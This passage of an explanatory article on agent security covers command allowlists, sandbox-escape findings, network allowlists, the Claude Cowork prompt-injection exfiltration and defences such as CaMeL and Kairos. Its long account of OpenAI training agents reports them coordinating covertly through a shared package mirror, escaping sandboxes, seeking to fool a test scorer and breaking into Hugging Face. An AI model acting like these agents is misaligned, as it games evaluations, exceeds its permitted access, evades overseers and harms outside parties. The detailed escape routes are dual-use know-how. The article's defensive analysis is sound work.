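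Since May 2026 Cursor has recommended a different mode, in which a classifier reviews commands that are neither on the list nor suitable for the sandbox. In July the documentation warned about the classifier's mistakes under the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". A later version, which covers changes up to October, keeps the warning but not the heading.

In version 1.3, Cursor fixed a flaw that had let attackers use prompt injection to run commands that weren't on its allowlist, according to Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-54131*. The flaw affected people who had switched from approving every command to using an allowlist, and its severity score was 6.4 out of 10.

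On Cursor's forum, a user complained in *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* that people shouldn't have to do research to set up a safe list. In reply, Cursor pointed instead to the sandbox, which confines the agent to the *workspace*, the project folder the user has opened. Cursor added that the sandbox offers little protection if someone opens the whole disk as a project.

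Other users couldn't tell what their lists did. In *How does command allowlist/denylist really work?*, one user had added a program's name to the allowlist and still got prompts for commands that began with it. The thread shows that Cursor once offered a denylist too. The current documentation doesn't describe a command denylist, but users can write plain-English instructions about what the classifier should tend to block.

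Google used to warn that Gemini CLI's list of blocked commands relied on simple string matching, was easy to bypass and was not a security mechanism. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* now marks that list as deprecated and no longer includes the warning. *Policy engine* describes the replacement, which has more precise rules and by default asks for confirmation when a command redirects its output to a file. But rules that block commands still work by matching text, so the old warning probably applies to them too. Google also warns that an underscore in the name of an outside tool server can make some rules "fail silently", which would leave the user unprotected without an error message.

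### Pillar Security's seven findings

On 20 July, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reported seven ways around the restrictions in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. They published the research for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors agents on developers' machines and so benefits when customers doubt an agent's built-in protections. But the findings have support beyond Pillar's word, because Google accepted two of them as valid and Pillar lists fixes for the other five.

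In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it, so the agent didn't need to break its sandbox. An attacker could trigger this with a prompt injection in a project's documentation or code comments. Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four types.

| Type of failure | What went wrong | Findings | Response |
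|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete denylist | The sandbox allowed every operation that its makers had not thought to block | One, in Antigravity | Google lowered its severity |
| Project settings that act as code | The agent changed a project's settings, and a program outside the sandbox ran what they specified | Three in Cursor and one in Antigravity | Cursor fixed its three, and Google lowered the severity of the other |
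| Command trusted by name | A command skipped approval because its name looked read-only, though its options could make it do more | One, in Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Privileged local service | The agent could ask a powerful service outside the sandbox to do what it couldn't do itself | One, affecting Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Pillar lists it as fixed |

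Only the Codex finding was strictly a failure of a command list, and it closely resembles the problem with sudo. The incomplete denylist repeats the mistake of allowing everything except what is listed. Cohen and colleagues describe such a list as "always one entry short", and an agent makes the missing entry easier to find because it can try one approach after another. The local service is another example of a confused deputy.

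The most common type, project settings that act as code, is also the hardest to prevent with a list. Programmers have long kept build and test instructions alongside their software, and their tools run those instructions automatically. This was convenient when a colleague had written and reviewed the settings. The flaws that let code run before Claude Code's trust dialog also came from project settings, but those settings arrived with a stranger's project, while in Pillar's cases the agent could write them as it worked.

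Cursor and Codex now prevent sandboxed commands from changing certain settings folders inside a project. This is a sensible fix, but it is another denylist. It works only if the vendor knows every place that other programs read instructions from, and a developer can install a new program at any time.

Google put both Antigravity reports in the category "other valid security vulnerabilities" and lowered their severity because the flaws were difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to get a developer to trust a malicious project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched either flaw. An attack is less severe if the victim has to take a step first, but programmers routinely open other people's projects, so this condition is fairly easy to meet.

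The restrictions in Cursor and Codex are closer to a security boundary than those in Antigravity, if the test is whether the maintainer fixes bypasses. The evidence is thin because it consists of a few bugs, and none of the companies promised to fix future ones.

Cohen and colleagues want vendors to base their rules on the complete command, including its options, the folder it runs in, the settings it reads and its possible side effects. OpenAI's Codex does some of this. In a mode that asks before running untrusted commands, it automatically runs only read operations that OpenAI considers safe, and it asks before running commands with certain options that redirect output or override settings. A vendor can do this analysis for a few dozen familiar commands but not for every program a developer might install, and an update to a program could make the analysis wrong.

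According to Docker, Pillar has also argued that agents should have full use of commands inside an isolated environment. The harness would then not need to predict what each command would do, because the environment would limit what any of them could reach.

### Withheld tools and permitted names

Suppose a museum wants an agent to answer visitors' questions about its collection. The museum keeps its catalogue in a program that can look up, edit and delete records. If the museum gives the agent a shell and permits only commands that begin with the program's name, the agent can look up a vase for a visitor, but it can also delete the vase's record.

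The museum could narrow the rule to the program's lookup function. That is safer, but the function might have an option to save its results over an existing file, or it might read a settings file that the agent can change. The rule permits the function by name and assumes its effects are harmless. To confirm that, somebody at the museum has to know everything the function can do under any options and settings, and check again after each update.

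Alternatively, the museum could give the agent no shell, only a tool that takes a record number and returns the record. If a visitor persuades the model to request the collection's deletion, the harness has no tool that can carry it out, so the limit is enforced however cleverly the visitor argues. The museum still has to check that the lookup tool does nothing else, but the tool can be a short piece of code whose only input is a number.

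| | Permitted name in a general shell | Tool that the harness never offers |
|---|---|---|
| What the museum must know | Every effect of the permitted command | What the remaining tools can do |
| What happens if the model turns hostile | It can use any effect of the command that the rule overlooks | It can ask for the missing tool but can't use it |
| What an update to the catalogue program can change | The effects of a command that is already on the list | Nothing, unless it changes one of the remaining tools |

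In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, if a user blocks only certain shell commands, the model still has the shell and the harness checks each command. If the user blocks a whole tool, the harness removes it from the text the model receives. Google calls removing the tool "more secure", and it also saves space in the model's input.

Hiding the tool mainly prevents wasted attempts. The protection comes from the harness, which won't run the tool even if the model asks for it. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models often disobeyed a system prompt that banned all tools. If the harness offers no tools, the model can't use any, whether or not it follows the prompt.

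Removing a tool protects a system only if none of the remaining tools can do the same job. Claude Code has a tool for fetching web pages, and the user can limit it to approved sites. Anthropic warns that this doesn't stop the agent from reaching other sites through the shell. A general shell can do the work of almost any other tool, so removing individual tools adds little protection while the agent still has the shell.

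Withholding tools therefore suits the museum better than it suits most programmers. A coding agent has to compile software, run tests and use whatever programs the project needs, and nobody can write a narrow tool for each in advance. A programmer can still remove the tools a task doesn't need, such as a connection to the company's customer database. For the remaining tools, the command list can reduce interruptions while a sandbox limits the damage.

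### Tool annotations

Agents also use tools from outside providers, and the harness often has to determine which of them need approval without information about how they work. The Model Context Protocol therefore lets a server attach *annotations* to its tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints, which the project added to the standard in March 2025.

| Hint | What the harness should assume if the server leaves it out |
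|---|---|
| The tool only reads | No |
| The tool may destroy something | Yes |
| Repeating the same request has no further effect | No |
| The tool deals with the outside world | Yes |

By default, the harness should assume that a server's tools may cause irreversible changes. A server can provide hints, called annotations, that describe its own tools, but a malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an honest developer can get a label wrong. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also says that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that applications must treat them with caution.

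Codex always asks for approval before running a tool whose annotations mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only. Codex can safely act on the destructive label because a server gains nothing by falsely marking its tool as dangerous. However, the rule catches a tool that deletes records only if the server labels it as destructive.

Gemini CLI lets users write rules that depend on a tool's annotations. A user could permit every tool annotated as read-only, which would avoid many approval prompts. But that rule would let each server's developer decide which of their tools skip approval, unless the user limits it to a named server they already trust.

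## Network allowlists and package mirrors

A *network allowlist* permits outbound connections from an agent's environment to certain addresses and blocks the rest. Allowing one address can permit many different effects, just as allowing one command name can on a command list. The allowlist is still useful because it stops an agent that has read a password from sending it directly to a thief's server that isn't on the list.

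### What an address doesn't show

Developers usually enforce the list with a *proxy*, a program that the agent's network traffic has to pass through. When the agent tries to open a connection, the proxy checks the destination against the list and allows or blocks the connection. Like the bank's payment service, the proxy is ordinary code, so persuasive text can't change how it applies the rule.

Suppose an accounting firm keeps its clients' records with a cloud storage company and wants an agent to sort them. The firm adds the storage company's address to the proxy's allowlist. Thousands of other customers use the same address, and one of them may be a thief. The address is the same whether the agent uses the firm's account or the thief's, whether it downloads a file or uploads one, and whether the file contains a logo or a tax return. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that doesn't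 decrypt it can check little besides the address.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its operator had limited which address the agent could call, but not whose reservation it could change. In CoSAI's view, a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a service, and a separate control has to determine what the agent may do there.

An allowlist can therefore fail even when every address on it belongs to the right company. Salesforce could fix its policy by removing the domain it no longer owned, but the accounting firm can't remove the storage company's address without preventing the agent from doing its job.

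### The Claude Cowork file upload

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs in a virtual machine that can contact only the network addresses on an allowlist. The list includes the address of Anthropic's API, because the product can't function without it.

An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this address to steal files. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage under the attacker's key. The proxy let the traffic through because the address was approved, and Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

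Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. When Anthropic approved its own address, it also approved uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

To fix this, Anthropic made a proxy inside the virtual machine inspect requests to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so a key hidden in a file no longer works. It also blocks requests that could get Anthropic's servers to fetch something from elsewhere. The check has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

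The new check tests whose account the agent is using, which the address doesn't show. Anthropic could build this check because it runs both the agent and the service. The accounting firm would need a similar check for each service on its list, including its storage company, and would have to know how each one identifies its customers.

Anthropic notes that the widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. That is a fair warning about custom software, but the proxy correctly applied the rule Anthropic gave it, and the mistake was expecting a rule about addresses to protect files.

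An approved server can also pass data on elsewhere. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October a filtering flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation. Vercel had not yet found a fix at the time.

### A package mirror with two jobs

The largest known failure of this kind involved a server that OpenAI had installed so that its agents could fetch software. Programmers usually install some ready-made software, called *packages*, from public collections on the internet. Many companies run a *package mirror*, a server of their own that fetches packages from these collections and keeps copies, so that installation is faster and still works when a public collection is unavailable.

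A mirror also lets a company disconnect its other machines from the internet, since they can get packages from the mirror. The company may come to rely on the mirror for security, although a mirror is mainly a way to distribute files.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company trained and tested agents in isolated environments, and many of them needed to install software. OpenAI gave them access to a mirror, built with JFrog's Artifactory, to make installation more reliable and reduce their direct contact with the outside world. Some agents could also browse the web through a separate, controlled service. For the others, the mirror was the only permitted connection to the outside.

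The mirror also gave agents a way to exchange information. OpenAI kept them in separate environments, but many used the same mirror with the same login credentials, so the separation did little to stop them from communicating.

### From notes in May to an intrusion in July

On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through the mirror and failed, but left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the mirror was working as a message board. The shared credentials already let them store files, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

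By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the mirror that let them reach the internet, partly by using information on the board. In late June, others gained administrator control of the mirror. They generated so much traffic that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its tests of hacking skill on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online. Later that day, agents that had trained while the old board existed set up a new one.

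Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, to measure the models' full skill. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and the agents that couldn't pass honestly looked for another way to pass.

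Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have material about the test. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet, and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, take credentials for its internal systems and download four private collections of source code.

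The replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026). A Hugging Face engineer told the magazine that the agent had been rather cautious and had only simulated every destructive request to the company's cloud provider. Its caution probably limited the damage, but Hugging Face could not have relied on it.

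OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board by 13 July. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

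OpenAI says the agents behind the attack were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many were already confident that their own tasks had no proper solution. This explanation fits the messages better, but it isn't certain. The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they caught it making errors. The message count is more reliable than any account of motives because it comes from a stored copy of the board.

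### Four warnings

OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour well before they broke into Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using the mirror as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
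| 4–5 July | The mirror crashed, and responders found that somebody had gained an administrator's control of it | Rebuilt the mirror and resumed the tests two days later |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity by the mirror's accounts | Stopped the test that day and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

By the time of the last of these warnings, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

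Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, emphasised the late May warning, when OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox and let the evaluation run. The decision on 27 June seems harder to defend, because by then the responders had correctly identified both the message board and the route into the network. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, but says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand how significant the agents' communication was.

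On 19 July, in an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape the mirror's container and take control of the host machine. From there they gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. A shared service in a container is particularly exposed to kernel flaws because so many agents can reach it.

### A flawed control and a borrowed one

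Part of this was an ordinary software failure. The mirror was supposed to stop its users from becoming administrators or sending requests to arbitrary destinations, but flaws in Artifactory let agents do both. JFrog treats such flaws as vulnerabilities. According to Willison, the release notes for one fixed version list eight of them and credit OpenAI with the reports. Artifactory's own access controls are therefore a security boundary by the practical test of whether the maintainer fixes bypasses.

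The message board was a different kind of failure because the original board didn't depend on any flaw. A package server exists to store files for other people to fetch, and the agents used it for that. Even if JFrog had fixed every vulnerability in the product, agents with shared credentials could still have left each other notes. OpenAI had relied on a convenience service to keep agents apart, which such services aren't meant to do.

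The mirror was poorly suited to that job in other ways too. Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse completely, but Artifactory handles many kinds of package and can run scripts its users add. These functions help programmers, and several also gave the agents a way in.

OpenAI also did not run the mirror as a security boundary. A maintainer who has promised to keep two parties apart normally stops a test on learning that one has got through. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue, evidently because they saw the agents' behaviour as odd test behaviour rather than a failed boundary.

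On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, so the incident doesn't show that network controls are useless. The agent then went through the mirror, which the controls had to allow as an exception. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) concludes that the agents were constrained by the boundary OpenAI could enforce, not by the task or limits it had in mind. The same applies to Cowork, where Anthropic intended Claude to use its interface only on the customer's behalf but enforced only the address.

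### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the mirror from this research environment. It now prohibits high-risk agents from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, but lets them use a store of saved web content when their work requires it. Two independent sets of network controls enforce these limits, one at the agent's sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services so that none provides an easier way around these controls.

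This last change matters most for the double-role problem. For every service an agent can reach, somebody has to ask what else that service can reach and who else uses it. The answers can change whenever an engineer adds a feature or a connection, so OpenAI plans to have its own models keep testing whether the limits hold.

OpenAI changed its procedures too. Automated monitors now check the models' reasoning as well as their actions, and can alert staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. That rule would probably have reversed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it's easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened.

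The company also points out that the agents ran without the safeguards its customers get. In its preliminary tests, the system prompt and harness from its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. But Lee and Lee note that such controls only make attacks less frequent. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. The number could have been lower because agents recruited each other, but a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

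### Whether sandboxing is enough

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 30 September 2026) takes up the wider question. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who tries not to work on AI, describes the post as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments.

People who think better sandboxes would be enough can point to the many ordinary mistakes OpenAI made. According to Green, an internal team saw the message board in May and did nothing, and the company acted only when the mirror crashed. It then rebuilt the server without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, and the agents used that flaw on 19 July. A company that patched promptly, gave each agent its own credentials and stopped the test at the first escape might have avoided the whole incident. OpenAI's report similarly says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication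 remain as important as ever, provided that no single control has to be perfect.

Others argue that agents are becoming too good at finding flaws for this to work. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape an ordinary virtual machine and concluded that off-the-shelf products expose too much code to attack. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later as a result of models turning to unacceptable methods when their tasks were hard.

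Events since July partly support the pessimists. Green notes that Anthropic has found similar incidents. About a week before the post, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a chatbot outside its environment. OpenAI was still putting its new controls in place, so the incident isn't a fair test of them, but it suggests that one round of repairs won't solve the problem.

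The two sides disagree less about what to do than this suggests. Nobody in the dispute proposes running agents without a sandbox, and OpenAI is both strengthening its sandboxes and changing how it trains its models. They disagree about how much a developer can safely rely on the sandbox, which depends on the agent. A strong sandbox may be enough for a model that makes clumsy mistakes, but it justifies much less confidence when the model can discover flaws that the sandbox's makers don't know about.

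Green describes another problem that would remain even if no agent ever escaped its sandbox. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If people's personal assistants passed instructions to each other in the same way through email, Slack or shared documents, they could spread a *worm*, a hostile program that copies itself from one machine to the next. One assistant would read a malicious message, follow it and pass it on to another. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will spread self-copying prompt injections, although Green had not seen this happen outside a laboratory.

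Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in, which shows how quickly agents can influence each other. But those agents had unusual reasons to cooperate. They were taking the same test, many had the same kind of impossible task, and OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in certain settings. A personal assistant that receives a strange request from someone else's assistant has less to gain by helping, and its developer can train it to be suspicious.

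A network allowlist can't stop a worm that spreads by email between AI assistants, because every message would travel through a service the user has approved. OpenAI could remove its package mirror because researchers can supply software to their agents in other ways, but people who want an assistant to answer their email have to give it access to email.

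## Moving enforcement outside the model

An email assistant needs access to email, so something has to judge each message it tries to send. Current designs let the model propose an action and leave the decision to ordinary code, which the model can't override. The bank's payment service did this for a single number. Email is harder because the same action can be helpful or theft, depending on the task.

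Suppose Maya, who runs a design studio, asks her AI assistant to summarise her email. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to forward the studio's client contracts to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and issues a command for the harness to send them. Without a further check, the harness does so, because Maya's account is allowed to send any file to anyone.

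The next day, Maya asks the assistant to send her price list to whoever requested it that morning. The model again reads a stranger's message and issues a tool call to send a file to an address in that message, but this time Maya wants the file sent. A good design would block the first call and allow the second.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork limits what the assistant can reach. Anthropic first built it around a virtual machine on the user's computer, with a separate Linux kernel, file system and set of processes. The virtual machine could access the folder the user chose to share and a folder of Claude's settings, but nothing else on the computer. Cowork could make a shared folder read-only, allow reading and writing, or allow reading and writing but not deleting.

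The user's passwords stayed in the host computer's password store and never entered the virtual machine. For each session, the virtual machine received a token with narrower permissions, which Anthropic could cancel without affecting the user's own login.

If Maya keeps her contracts in a folder she hasn't shared, code in the virtual machine can't read them, however persuasive the stranger's message is. That code can't steal her email password either. But if she has shared the folder and connected her email account, the assistant has legitimate access to both, and the virtual machine has no rule against using them together.

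Even a limit on folders takes some care to enforce. A shared folder can contain a link to a file outside it. Software that checks only the link's location may approve that file, so Anthropic advises developers to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

### Why the agent loop moved out

Anthropic originally ran the *agent loop*, the main part of the harness, inside the virtual machine with everything else. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host computer, and only code execution stayed inside the virtual machine.

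It also moved users' locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and could break when the virtual machine updated, and some needed to work with other programs on the host.

Anthropic says that moving the loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricted any code the agent ran. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that the loop also read and wrote files in shared folders and fetched web pages, and that the application's own permission system controlled this access. Some of the protection therefore moved from a widely tested virtual machine to newer code that Anthropic had written for one product. In July, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had shown how Cowork could escape its limits and access files on a Mac, and that Anthropic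 had partly fixed the problem.

Anthropic changed the design again in October. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explains that users disliked how much disk space and battery power the virtual machine used, and that their work stopped when they closed their laptops. The new version runs the virtual machine in the cloud, with a separate sandbox for each session, and the desktop app fetches files from the user's computer when the agent needs them. Anthropic keeps the older design only for existing desktop deployments.

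Rieseberg gave practical reasons for the move, but it probably helps security too. An attacker who broke out of the virtual machine would now be on Anthropic's servers instead of on Maya's laptop. The desktop app still has to enforce the limits on which of her files it hands over.

Isolation also hides the agent from a company's security team. Many companies install software that monitors each machine for signs of an attack. The local version of Cowork appeared as a single process that this software couldn't inspect. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

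### CaMeL's separate planner

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, controls how an agent uses its access. Its capabilities are tags that record where a piece of data came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's are unforgeable references to files.

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an assistant between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system works. For Maya's price list, it would do the following:

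1. A *privileged model* sees Maya's request but none of her email. It writes a short program that gets the morning's messages, finds the address of the person who asked for the price list and sends the file there.
2. An *interpreter*, an ordinary program that runs the plan, fetches the messages.
3. A *quarantined model* reads them and returns an address. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction can't make it send anything.
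4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from a stranger's message. Anything it derives from the address gets the same tag.
5. Before the interpreter sends the file, a policy written in code checks the tags. If the policy doesn't trust the address, the interpreter blocks the email or asks Maya to approve it.

When Maya asks only for a summary, the privileged model writes a plan with no step for sending files. The stranger's message can't add one, because the privileged model never reads that message. Security researchers call this property *control-flow integrity*.

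The tags deal with a weakness in Willison's original proposal. A hostile message can't change the plan, but it might trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of the customer's. The policy can catch this because the tag shows that the address came from an untrusted source.

The same policy also blocks the email with Maya's price list until she approves it, because the customer's real address came from a stranger too. If nobody is available to approve it, the task fails. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may suffer from approval fatigue.

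### How much usefulness CaMeL gives up

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with its security policies switched on, using GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the undefended agent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another test in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks.

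Both tests compared CaMeL with a competing design that the testers had built themselves. Hempel and colleagues also ran CaMeL without anyone to approve blocked actions, so their figure probably understates how useful it would be to someone like Maya, who could approve the price list. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) had less reason to make CaMeL look bad, because they were extending it in *CaMeLoT*. In their test with a small Claude model, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Of the rest, 22 failed because the model's plan didn't do what the user had asked, which a better planner might fix.

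Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found evidence that CaMeL impairs stronger models less. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and left the data policies off, so they mainly measured the effect of planning in advance. CaMeL reduced GPT-4.1's task completion rate from 78.4% to 38.1%, but GPT-5.5's only from 86.6% to 73.2%. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected problem, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the steps and branches already in its program.

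GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks in this test without CaMeL. On these figures, CaMeL reduced the model's usefulness by about 13 percentage points and gave no measurable benefit, which is a serious objection to using it with the best models. But the attacks were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep adapting. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it should also hold against new attacks.

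### Gaps between agents and between branches

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent and can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database and another to send messages. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent then sent job applicants' details to an outside address, even though CaMeL protected each of the three agents.

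Anthropic had warned in May that an agent might trust another agent's output too readily because it came from inside the system. Multi-CaMeL, proposed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, addresses this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter prevents tool output from entering the instruction channel. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Ordinary CaMeL had already reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed, and multi-CaMeL reduced it further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

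Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are even harder to plan for, because the planner can't know which windows or notices will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write many alternative branches in advance, and their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still can't add an action to the plan, but can influence which branch the agent takes, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expects to close.

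Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects an office computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner the location of the violation and requests a new plan. CaMeL's own policies check one action at a time as the plan runs, so they may detect a missing approval only after the agent has done most of the work.

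### Kairos and the option to wait

Kairos, a system built by Hempel and colleagues, runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and doesn't require a special planner. A monitor at the machine's edge checks file changes and network requests, applying the idea of a reference monitor to everything that leaves the machine. The same checks apply whether the agent makes a tool call or runs a script it wrote, so it can't avoid them by choosing a different command.

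The monitor can do three things with an action:

- **Release it**, if the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the recipient may have the data.
- **Refuse it**, if it breaks an explicit rule.
- **Hold it**, if neither applies.

The monitor saves a held file change to a copy that only the agent can see. It can also hold a request to send something and give the agent a stand-in reply so it can keep working. A decision-maker must release or refuse the action before it becomes irreversible. The decision-maker can be a person, but Hempel and colleagues used a second language model. The decision-maker can release actions that the monitor has held, but can't overrule a refusal.

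In both of Maya's cases the address comes from a stranger, so the monitor holds each email. The second model then compares the email with Maya's request. It should block the email with the contracts, because she asked only for a summary, and release the one with the price list, because she asked the assistant to send it.

Waiting can also reveal what an action was for. Hempel and colleagues describe a coding agent that follows a setup guide and adds a small program to run whenever it records a change to the project. Many legitimate projects use such programs, so the monitor holds the addition and lets the agent continue. When it runs, the program tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks this, and the decision-maker has good reason to discard the program.

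These are Hempel and colleagues' AgentDojo results with GPT-4.1:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would otherwise hold | About the same as full Kairos | 42.7% |
| Full Kairos, with a model deciding on held actions | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The strict version of Kairos completed about half as many tasks as the full version and was no safer in this test. Most of CaMeL's lost usefulness may therefore come from refusing doubtful actions outright, though the two systems differ in other ways. In runs without an attack, the monitor itself released 83% of the agent's actions, so the second model had relatively few to review, and it wrongly refused only one.

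Kairos did less well in harder tests. Against an attacker who rewrote the hidden instructions after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. But under attack the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks, down from 55.5%, partly because later steps often depended on actions the monitor was holding.

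The benchmarks use simulated tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected them to Kairos through an adapter. The experiments therefore test Kairos's decisions but not whether an agent could break out of the virtual machine. Kairos traces data by looking for matching text and assumes that the agent won't disguise it. A hostile agent that disguised data would still have to send everything through the monitor, but the monitor might release something it should have held.

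### Decisions that depend on meaning

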